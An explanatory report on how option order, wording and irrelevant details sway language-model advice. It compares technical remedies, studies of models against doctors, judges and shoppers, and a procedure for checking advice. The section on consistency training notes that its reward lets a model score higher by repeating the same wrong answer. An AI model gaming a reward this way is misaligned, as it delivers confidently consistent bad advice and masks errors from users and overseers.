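Swapping the flats changes none of these calculations, so each flat's probability stays the same. The calculations take one pass through the model, however many options there are. However, tree attention lets the model compare the options only at the final step, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues' order-independent method lets it use information from each option when processing the others.

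### Eight methods compared

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested eight methods on one small decision model, which they built from Qwen3-1.7B and trained on about 890,000 examples. They used seven sets of questions, ranging from school science to web navigation. The table shows average and worst-case accuracy across all seven sets. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested.

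| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 57.5% | 1 pass |
| Position correction | 67.9% | 55.4% | 1 pass, plus a sample in several orders |
| Separate temperature for each place | 68.0% | 57.5% | 1 pass |
| Training on shuffled lists, two rounds | 68.6% | 58.8% | 1 pass |
| Averaging 2 random orders | 68.3% | 61.3% | 2 passes |
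| Averaging 8 random orders | 68.7% | 65.1% | 8 passes |
| Shortlist, then rotation | 68.5% | 68.5% | 14 to 32 times the tokens |
| Encoding each option separately | 60.5% | 60.5% | 1 short pass per option, plus 1 for the question |
| Tree attention, added without retraining | 66.8% | 66.8% | 1 pass |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 67.9% | 1 pass |

The eighth method, rotating the full list, took too much computation to test on the two sets with the most options. On the three sets furthest from the training data, it raised worst-case accuracy from 47.1% to 55.5%. Averaging eight random orders raised it slightly more, to 56.1%.

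Neither of the methods that adjust for each option's position helped. Position correction lowered worst-case accuracy, mostly on three small datasets with long option lists. On CLINC150, which has 151 options, the bias was estimated from only about ten questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the sensitivity depends on the particular question, which fits the résumé results.

Training on shuffled lists produced a small gain, which more training didn't increase. After four rounds, average accuracy on the three unfamiliar sets fell from 59.5% to 57.1%, probably because the model was overfitting to repeated examples. Four rounds with a fixed order lowered accuracy even more, so the shuffling itself seems to have helped.

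Three methods eliminated the sensitivity completely. The first scores each option alone to make a shortlist, then averages over rotations of the shortlist. It was accurate but slow, typically taking 2.8 seconds to respond on CLINC150, compared with 0.04 seconds for the unmodified model. The second encodes each option without the question, which lowered average accuracy by 7.4 points. On negated questions such as "which of these is not a mammal?", where an option's meaning depends heavily on the question, its accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified model.

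Tree attention was the best compromise. When the researchers used it in training, average accuracy didn't fall, but each training step took about 20% longer. Adding it to an already trained model without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, presumably because that model had learned to use information from earlier options. Response times barely changed for short requests, but with long documents the typical response time rose from 0.41 to 0.60 seconds.

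A model that is unaffected by option order isn't always the better choice. The researchers also trained a larger version with tree attention, which scored 74.3% in every order. d3-mini, a released model of similar size, averaged 78.9% across orders but got only 72.7% of questions right in every order. Someone who asks a question once is therefore more likely to get the right answer from d3-mini. The larger tree-attention model is more attractive when two people with the same case must get the same result, or when someone could manipulate the order.

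Tree attention also requires a clear boundary between the question and the options. Prompts from document-routing software have one, but a long message in which a person describes two job offers may not. Only the company that runs a closed model can add tree attention to it, and models with unusual attention layers would need their own version.

### Training for consistent answers

These comparisons used a model that answers in a single pass. Models that write out their reasoning can learn consistency through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some answers more than others. One common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to a question and scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

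In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) modified GRPO to put answers to all orders of a question into one group, so that an answer that succeeds in a favourable order is compared with answers from less favourable ones. They also added a reward for agreement between orders.

When Llama 3.1 8B judged pairs of chatbot answers from a test called MT-Bench, most of its improvement came from reasoning before it answered. The untrained model chose the same answer in both orders 25.2% of the time when it answered directly and 68.2% when it reasoned first. Training it to reason with ordinary GRPO raised this to 80.6%, and the new method raised it to 88.0%. The new method's gain over ordinary GRPO was about 7 points, and only 1 point for the larger Qwen3-32B.

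Consistency also depended on the kind of change. During training, the answers' letters and positions changed together. On another collection of answer pairs, the trained Llama model gave the same judgment 87.2% of the time when both changed, but 66.9% when only the positions changed and 62.8% when only the letters did. On a harder collection, it gave the same judgment in only 45.5% of pairs when only the positions changed, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

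An earlier attempt, from December 2025, applied GRPO to advice about jobs and investments. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* gave Llama 3.2 1B pairs of questions that differed only in whether the person was male or female. The reward combined how informative the answers were with how similar they were in this respect, using Shannon entropy. If $p(v)$ is the share of the text made up by symbol $v$, the entropy is

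$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy measures how varied the text is, not what it recommends. "Choose Mill Road, not Park Street" and "Choose Park Street, not Mill Road" give opposite advice but contain the same symbols, so they have the same entropy and would receive the full reward for consistency.

Training reduced the average gap between answers for men and women from 0.06 to almost zero for jobs and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investments. Neither original gap was statistically significant, so the study provides little evidence that training fixed a real problem, and it provides no evidence that the recommendations themselves became more consistent.

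### Consistently wrong, or deaf to what matters

Order averaging does not reduce the effect of irrelevant details. If a drug advertisement comes before the question, it comes before every reordered version too, so it influences all the answers being averaged. The result may even look more trustworthy, because the model now picks the advertised drug in every order. Tree attention has the same problem, because the advertisement would be part of the background that all the options share.

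Training for consistency can be applied to irrelevant details, but the reward has to be right. In Zheng and colleagues' method, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, while agreement between the two orders earns 1 point and disagreement loses 1. (Small rewards for length and format make little difference.)

| Answers in the two orders | Rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 and 2 | 2 |
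| One right, one wrong | 0 and −2 | −1 |
| Both wrong | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The model gets the highest reward for being right in both orders, but it gets more for being wrong in both than for being right in only one. A model that can't work out the answer can therefore raise its reward by making the same mistake every time. Accuracy still rose on most of the tests. But most personal decisions, unlike exam questions and rated chatbot answers, have no answer key, and without the reward for being right, consistent bad advice would score as well as consistent good advice.

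The reward used for job and investment advice has no answer key and doesn't encourage the model to change its advice when a relevant fact changes. That may be acceptable for a question about which data structures to study before an interview. But the same paper notes that medical advice should depend on age, other illnesses and pregnancy. If a developer treated "I am pregnant" as an irrelevant personal detail and rewarded the model for giving the same answer with and without it, the model could learn to recommend a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy.

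## How models compare with human advisers

A model that changes its advice when the options are reordered may still be more consistent than the person it would replace. Order and presentation also influence doctors, judges and shoppers, so a model's results are more informative when people have done the same task. Few studies have tested both models and people. Of the five comparisons below, only the medical one collected new answers from people. The others gave models a task that people had done in an earlier experiment, in one case twenty years ago.

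### Medical students and rewritten cases

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) built *The MedPerturb Dataset* from 200 medical cases. They rewrote 100 of them in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. They turned the other 100 into conversations between an AI doctor and an AI patient, then summarised each conversation. With the originals, this made 800 texts.

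For each text, three medical students said whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come to a clinic, and whether they needed a resource such as a lab test. In total, 36 students gave 7,200 answers. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med 70B each answered the same questions three times at temperature 0.7. The earlier study of patient messages used the same gender and language changes but didn't test how people respond to them.

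Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and style affect models more than people, while summaries affect people more than models. The evidence about gender and style rests on *mutual information*, which measures how well an adviser's answer to one version predicts the answer to another. If $P(a,b)$ is the share of cases that get answer $a$ in the original version and $b$ in the altered one, then

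$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison, but the measure can give a steadier adviser a lower score. A model that said "no" to all 100 patients in both versions would score 0 even though its advice never changed, because answers that are the same for every patient carry no information. An adviser who said "yes" to half the patients in each version but changed the answer for 20 of the 100 would score 0.28. The models' answers also varied little between patients, since they hardly ever recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended a resource.

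The result for clinic visits may be more reliable, since the researchers describe only the other two sets of answers as this lopsided. The study of patient messages provides better evidence that style affects models, because it counted changes in the advice directly.

When students read summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and resources 20% less often, while the models' averages barely moved. The students may have been responding sensibly to missing information. The AI patient answered only what the AI doctor asked, so the summary would leave out any symptom that never came up, and fewer symptoms are a good reason to order fewer tests. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. The models' advice also had little room to change, because a model that orders tests for nearly everyone will still do so after a poor summary.

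### Steady advisers can disagree

No student read two versions of the same case, because that might have revealed what the researchers had altered. The study therefore can't show whether any individual student would have given the same advice on both versions. Suppose 60% of students would send a certain patient to a clinic however the message was worded, and the other 40% never would. The wording affects none of them, but if one randomly chosen student reads the original and another reads the altered version, their answers will differ 48% of the time.

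The correction for repeated answers from a model also works here. Two students who read the *same* version of this case would also give different answers 48% of the time, and subtracting that rate leaves an effect of zero. The average shift after summaries doesn't need this correction, because chance differences between students wouldn't consistently favour managing at home.

Advisers can also agree with each other and still give inconsistent advice. Two copies of a model that always picks the first option will agree on every question, but both will change their advice whenever a different option is listed first.

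In MedPerturb, the students agreed with one another less than the models did. All three students gave the same answer about 14% less often than all the models did, and their Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was about 0.12 lower. These differences were not statistically significant for the gender and style changes. The contrast was clearer for the conversations and summaries, because the students agreed least on summaries, where the models agreed most.

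Patients have reason to care about differences between doctors as well as the effects of wording. For a patient who sees only one doctor, which doctor they see may matter more than how they word the message. Medical students may also disagree with one another more than experienced doctors would.

### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

A *nudge* is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, *PNAS*, June 2026) tested 14 models on a game that people had played in a 2023 experiment. Players see a table of baskets with different prizes, but the values are hidden. They can reveal as many values as they like, losing points for each one, and then choose a basket. Their score is the value of its prizes minus the points they lost.

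In some rounds, the game offered the player a default basket at the start. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini accepted 99% of these defaults, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted all of them.

Always accepting the default worked well in this game because the simple rule that chose it usually picked a good basket. The default raised people's average score from 161 to 175, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179. The same habit would hurt buyers on a website where a seller chooses the default.

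Suggestions are a better test of undue influence because the game picked the suggested basket at random. However, it also revealed one of that basket's valuable prizes for free, which gave some reason to choose it. People took 35% of suggestions made at the start and 25% of those made after they had provisionally chosen a basket. Many models took 42% to 77% of the late suggestions. o3 Mini took early suggestions more often than people did but took only 7% of late ones, although late suggestions were worth no less.

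The game highlighted a row of prizes by charging 1 point instead of 3 to reveal a value in it. When another row was more important, people started with the highlighted row 57% of the time, compared with 83% to 100% for eight of the models. These figures count only the first value revealed, not the final choice. Revealing a value for 1 point may be worthwhile even in a less important row.

GPT-4o mini changed its choices for weak reasons and failed to respond to good ones. It accepted every default, but it didn't benefit from better information. The game revealed six values for free, and as the selection became more helpful, people's average score rose from 163 to 170 and then 175, while GPT-4o mini's stayed between 130 and 138.

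Stronger reasoning models did much better. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from people on defaults, suggestions or misleading highlights. GPT-5's results depended on how much it reasoned. At its lowest setting it accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions, and both rates fell to around human levels or below only at the medium setting. In the game with defaults, medium reasoning cost about 100 times as much as the lowest setting, and low reasoning nearly 30 times as much.

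Cherep and colleagues describe the overall improvement from more reasoning as inconsistent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading highlights more often when it reasoned more. The evidence on reasoning length and position bias is also mixed. People accept 88% of defaults in this game, so matching them is a modest standard.

### Evidence in a different order

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal training. Everyone read simplified versions of real criminal cases, each with one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Some gave a rating only at the end, and others also gave one halfway through. The table shows the average final ratings.

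| Adviser | Ratings given | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Whatever came last had more influence on both people and the two models. Averaged over the two procedures, moving the incriminating evidence to the end raised the rating by 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The mix of cases differed slightly from row to row, which could account for part of a gap as small as 0.23. But GPT-5.2 still showed a clear order effect after the researchers allowed for differences between cases.

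Asking for a rating halfway through increased the influence of the later evidence on people, but it raised GPT-4o's final rating whichever order the evidence came in. A lawyer who asked GPT-4o for a first impression would therefore have got a harsher final verdict.

The researchers also tried three sets of instructions on the models. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled its order effect, adding 0.39 points. None of the three sets removed the effect from either model.

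The published statistics suggest that when the case, the order of the evidence and the procedure stayed the same, the ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points for GPT-5.2, 1 point for GPT-4o and 2.5 points for people. Which person judged a defendant would usually matter more than the order of the evidence, but with GPT-4o the order would matter more than the variation between runs.

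GPT-5.2 was the steadiest adviser in this experiment by both measures. It may not have been the most accurate, since the comparison doesn't score ratings against a correct verdict. The models also read the Polish cases in English translation.

### Long lists and sympathetic defendants

People can be much more sensitive than models to an option's place in a list. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, people browsed 48 unfamiliar songs, listened to a few and downloaded the ones they liked. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a text version of the task. Each model picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. With the titles in random order, most models picked about equally from every part of the list, but GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B modestly preferred titles near the top. Hashemi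 and colleagues attribute the much stronger position bias in people to the effort of considering 48 songs.

Picks can be evenly spread even when option order affects them, because the effects can cancel out. Models can also do badly on long lists when the task is harder, as Llama 3.1 8B did with 160 diagnoses. Still, the music results show that a list long enough to tire a person doesn't necessarily produce the same bias in a model.

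Models also compare well with judges, at least by one standard. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Law students in the earlier experiment resembled GPT-4o, and Posner and Saran couldn't get the model to behave more like a judge by changing its instructions.

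If precedent should affect a decision and sympathy should not, GPT-4o responded correctly to both and the judges to neither. But the 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight for each, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect of precedent on their decisions.

Posner's later experiments support the same conclusion. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports on a lecture he gave in April 2026. In a case about which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

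Posner doesn't conclude that models would make better judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them on the bench. Whether his objection succeeds depends on whether sympathy is irrelevant. Sympathy can make a judge lenient just because a defendant seems likeable, which is an irrelevant detail, but it can also help a judge notice that a rule produces an unjust result, which may be a reason the rule left out. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it records only the decision.

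Four of these comparisons included GPT-4o, which was steady in only two. It ignored sympathy and picked about equally from every part of the song list, but it accepted every default, and its answers changed slightly more than people's did when the evidence was reordered.

As a rough pattern, the comparisons suggest that people tend to be less steady than models when a task takes a lot of attention or arouses feelings about someone, while models tend to be less steady when the prompt seems to hint at what to choose, such as through a default or a suggestion. The best reasoning models are close to people in handling such hints. The order of evidence sways both people and models, though the newer of the two models was much less sensitive to it.

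### One shared bias or many scattered errors

Suppose 1,000 people face the same choice, and each adviser has a 10% chance of recommending the worse option. If they consult 1,000 human advisers whose errors are independent, about 100 people will get bad advice, and the number will rarely fall outside 80 to 120. If they all ask one model in the same words, and its answer doesn't vary, the expected number is still 100, but there's a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does.

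The general rule involves the correlation between errors. If each adviser's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two advisers have correlation $\rho$, the average error of $N$ advisers has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. When copies of one model make the same mistake, $\rho$ is close to 1, and consulting more of them barely reduces the variance.

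Errors are also easier to notice when only some advisers make them. If 100 advisers out of 1,000 recommend a different option, clients who compare the advice they received or get a second opinion may discover the disagreement. Comparing answers won't reveal a mistake that every copy of a model makes. Posner said of close legal cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Different judges would also decide such cases differently, while one model might settle every similar case the same way.

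A shared bias doesn't always produce shared errors. If a model favours the first option and 1,000 users each list two flats in whatever order comes to mind, the bias will help each flat about equally often. Users are more likely to get the same error when something gives them all the same order, such as a shopping site that always lists its own brand first. A shared default has the same effect. At the rates in the *PNAS* study, 120 of 1,000 people offered the same bad default would decline it, but none of 1,000 copies of GPT-4o would. A seller would also gain more from a trick if it worked on every customer's assistant.

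Human errors aren't fully independent either. Everyone on a jury hears the evidence in the same order, so adding jurors won't remove an effect that order has on all of them. Averaging the ratings of 12 people like those in the criminal-evidence study would reduce the standard deviation from about 2.5 points to 0.7, but the average would still shift by 1.3 points when the order changed. The shift for GPT-5.2 would be 0.4 points, so a shared bias in a model can do less harm than a larger one that people share.

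Shared errors can grow when advisers see one another's choices. In another part of the music experiment, each model could see how many times earlier copies of itself had recommended each song. Hashemi and colleagues compared the songs' resulting popularity with what the same model recommended without the counts. The difference was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when the titles were in random order, and about four times as large when the most popular songs came first. GPT-5 came close to the human level in the sorted version, but most models without reasoning were far above it.

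People also recovered better than the models did. In 15 of 16 human groups, the songs' popularity moved closer to people's independent preferences in the second half of the experiment, while the average change was close to zero when the models saw songs sorted by popularity. The human participants listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them, so the exact ratios between the human and model results mean little. Popularity can be a good reason to try a song when it reflects many separate judgments, but a thousand recommendations from copies of one model contain much less independent information than a thousand separate judgments.

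Bessis and colleagues warn that if many people rely on one system with a consistent bias, it could amplify biased decisions instead of reducing them. Relying on one system also makes the bias easier to study and correct. A tester can give GPT-5.2 the same case hundreds of times with the evidence in both orders, which would be impractical with a human judge, and a developer who fixes the problem fixes it for every user at once. Until someone finds and corrects the bias, everyone who gives the model the evidence in the same order gets a rating skewed in the same direction.

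## Deciding how far to rely on the advice

If exactly one option is right and a model gives different answers to two equivalent versions of a question, at least one answer is wrong. This makes it possible to work out a minimum error rate without knowing any of the right answers. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of wrong answers in the two versions and $f$ the flip rate. Every flip includes at least one wrong answer, so $e_1 + e_2$ is at least $f$, and the average error rate satisfies

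$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \geq \frac{f}{2}$$

When 100 questions are each asked in two versions, a flip rate of 20% means that at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, an average error rate of at least 10%. The true rate can be much higher, because the answers that stay the same may also be wrong. In the earlier invented test of 200 decisions, the flip rate of 25% implied an error rate of at least 12.5%, but the model was wrong 27.5% of the time.

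The tester shouldn't subtract repeat variation here, since a wrong answer is wrong whether order or chance produced it. The minimum error rate implied by a flip rate depends on how flips are counted. Hanna and Feng counted a question as changed if any of four rotations changed the answer, so each changed question guarantees only one wrong answer in four. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate of 23% therefore implies an error rate of at least about 6%, and its actual error rate was 16%.

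The bound doesn't hold when both options are equally good. If 15 of the 20 flips in 100 questions occur on true ties, only the other 5 must involve a wrong answer, and the minimum error rate falls to 2.5%. The bound also fails if the two versions aren't equivalent, or if the question has no single right answer, as with many moral dilemmas.

### Finding errors without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the metamorphic testing described earlier to tasks where even experts can't reliably check the answers. Some of its rules require a model's answers to different questions to be consistent with each other. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving. A model that breaks this rule has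 made an error, but the rule doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then decide again after they had made each criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The researchers also found contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating certain boards, which makes no difference to the game, changed its estimate of a player's chance of winning by as much as 69%. Such large changes were very rare, but they show that a system can perform well overall and still make serious errors in individual decisions.

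The same logic applies to two advisers answering the same questions. Suppose one model approves 30 of 100 loan applications and another approves 70 of them. They must disagree on at least 40, so they can't both be more than 80% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this kind of reasoning in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* to build alarms that go off only when at least one model must be below a required standard.

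Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be completely correct, but two who always agree could have any level of accuracy. A flip rate of zero therefore doesn't show whether the advice is correct.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how often a model is wrong when its answer stays the same across versions of a question. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams, and changed each question in up to ten ways, including reordering the options, rewording the text and adding irrelevant details. For each kind of change, they compared the answer to the original question with the answers to three altered versions.

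| Answers across the versions | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The less consistent answers were wrong about a third of the time, so a change of answer was a useful warning. But most answers were consistent, so they still accounted for 60% of all errors. Keeping only the consistent answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

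Consulting the other model would not have caught many of the remaining errors. Of the 4,264 items that both models received, both got 282 wrong. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the models' errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 45.

Models that give more consistent answers tend to give better ones, but the strength of the connection varies. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that results on some checks had a correlation above 0.9 with forecasting performance, while other checks revealed little about it. When they adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts did better on those checks but not on others, and were no more accurate. In a preliminary experiment by Caspar Oesterheld, 32 models rated critiques of arguments on philosophical and other conceptual topics. The correlation between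 inconsistency and error was only 0.38, and GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, was among the most consistent.

### What a flip rate means in practice

A flip rate of 20% means that about one in five similar questions would have received different advice in the other version of the prompt. The rate doesn't show whether a particular person's question is one of them, so that person usually learns more by asking again with the options reversed than from the published rate.

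How to respond when the advice flips depends on how much harm each mistake could do. Someone choosing between two flats can treat the flip as a near tie and follow personal taste. But if one answer is to rest and the other is to go to hospital, it is safer for the patient to get medical help, because an unnecessary trip usually does much less harm than a missed emergency.

A professional who asks for a second opinion has a different problem, because the model may confirm a mistake. Suppose a doctor chooses between two diagnoses in each of 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. The doctor always lists the preferred diagnosis first when consulting a model. The model gives the same answer in both orders in 80% of cases, and 90% of those answers are right. In the other 20%, it picks whichever diagnosis comes first.

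If these rates are the same for the doctor's 200 errors, the model corrects 144 of them and confirms 56. In 40 of the 56, it agrees only because the doctor's choice came first. Asking in both orders would expose those 40 and leave 16 that the model confirms in either order. The model would also flip on 160 of the doctor's 800 correct diagnoses, which might then need another look. In practice, cases that are hard for the doctor may also be hard for the model, so flips could be more common among the doctor's mistakes.

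A flip rate matters most when a system decides thousands of cases and the listing order favours some people. Suppose hiring software compares 10,000 pairs of applicants, who are equally strong on average, and 20% of the results flip when the order is reversed. If all the flips favour the applicant listed first, that applicant wins 60% of the time and the other wins 40%. Software that lists applicants alphabetically would give the same people an advantage every time they applied. Random order would spread the advantage evenly, but 2,000 results would still depend on who was listed first. An applicant who loses because of the order can't run the comparison again with the order reversed.

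The table applies these examples to three flip rates. The third column assumes, as above, that the doctor makes 200 errors and that every flip favours the diagnosis listed first.

| Flip rate | Minimum error rate if one option is right | Doctor's errors confirmed because of order, per 1,000 cases | Hiring results that depend on order, per 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 4 | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 1,000 |
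| 20% | 10% | 40 | 2,000 |

### What happens when people take the advice

The effect of advice also depends on how people ask for it and whether they follow it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial that gave 1,298 people in Britain one or two of ten medical scenarios. Each person had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024.

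When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition and about as likely to choose the right course of action.

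The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also added wrong suggestions or gave too much weight to a minor detail.

In the trial's best-known example, two people described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. According to a caption in the paper, only the person told to seek emergency care had said the headache came on suddenly. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted *New York Times* article, instead attributes the different advice to slightly different descriptions of the same symptoms.

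Sudden onset is an important warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the two messages differed in a relevant way and the opposite advice isn't a flip. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the symptoms both people reported already called for urgent care. The model could also have asked how the headache began. The example is much better evidence that the model failed to get the relevant facts than that irrelevant wording changed its advice.

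An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had phased out the tested model and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. According to the company's data, they were also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more follow-up questions addresses the problem in the headache example, and the trial's exact percentages probably don't apply to current models. But the models in the trial already did far better alone than when people used them, so better answers to complete questions don't guarantee better decisions by users. For this reason, Bean and colleagues recommend testing models with real users before deployment.

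Professionals can also have trouble using good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians assisted by language models diagnosed only marginally better than unassisted physicians, and both groups did worse than the models alone. The invented example is therefore optimistic in assuming that the doctor benefits from every correction.

An early experiment suggests that people can follow inconsistent moral advice without realising how much it affects them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) describe asking ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT sometimes gave arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans a dilemma about a runaway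 trolley and one of ChatGPT's answers.

Participants' judgments moved towards the advice they had read. When they were asked whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley, the advice reversed the majority view. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human-sounding "moral advisor". Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

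The analysis includes only the 767 people who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so the effect may be smaller among less attentive readers. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of rewording from variation between repeats, though the cause makes little difference to the person reading the advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a later study of 1,925 people, found that ChatGPT's advice had a similar influence to expert advice. It also affected some decisions outside morality, though not every decision was susceptible.

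### A procedure for using the advice

These results suggest checking advice before acting on it, because people may not notice its influence afterwards.

1. Ask the question in both orders, each time in a new conversation. If the decision matters, ask at least twice in each order.
2. Remove any detail that may be irrelevant, or change it, and ask again.
3. If the recommendation flips, compare the reasons and look for the fact that would decide between them. If that fact isn't available, consult another source.
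4. Before letting software act on the advice, set a limit on the flip rate and decide what will happen to cases that flip.

In an invented hiring case, a manager has to choose between two applicants for a payroll job. Clark has six years of experience but has never used the company's software. Young has two years of experience, all with that software. Clark also spent a year out of work.

The manager asks a model to choose between Clark and Young, twice with each name first. The model recommends whoever is listed first all four times. Four answers are not much evidence, but they are enough to show that the manager shouldn't rely on any one of them.

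The manager then considers the year out of work. It could matter if payroll rules changed during that year, but they didn't, so the manager removes that detail and asks again. The recommendation still flips, which suggests the gap wasn't the main cause.

The model's reasons are more helpful. Answers favouring Clark emphasise experience, and those favouring Young emphasise the software. Both points are true, and the choice depends on how quickly a new employee has to work alone. The manager learns that software training takes two days and that the current payroll clerk will stay for a month. After the manager adds these facts to both versions, the model recommends Clark every time.

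The recommendation now has a reason that the manager can check, though this doesn't prove that Clark is the better choice. The manager should add facts because they bear on the decision, rather than keep adding them until the model recommends a favourite. If the new facts hadn't settled the choice, a short payroll exercise for both applicants would have been a better guide than asking the model again.

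Now suppose the company wants software to compare 10,000 pairs of applicants a year. Its staff can review 200 flipped cases, so it sets the limit at 2% before running any tests. It then tries the model on 400 pairs of past applicants, in both orders. Eight flips would be exactly 2%, but with a sample this small the true rate could easily be 3%. A sensible pass mark is three flips or fewer, which would occur only about 4% of the time if the true rate were 2%. A test of 150 pairs could also work, but the company would have to see no flips.

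Passing this test doesn't show that the model chooses good employees. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample with known answers before trusting consistency in a new field. Few hiring decisions have a known answer, but experienced recruiters could judge some of the pairs without seeing the model's choices. The company should also include control pairs in which one applicant clearly meets the requirements and the other doesn't.

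Once the software is in use, it can run every pair in both orders and send any case where the advice changes to a person, so that order alone never decides a case. The company should repeat the whole test whenever the model changes, because an old result may not describe the current model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas shifted from one version to the next.

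### What the law requires

In the European Union, the hiring software would probably count as a *high-risk* AI system under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must design these systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently on both throughout their lifecycle. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people.

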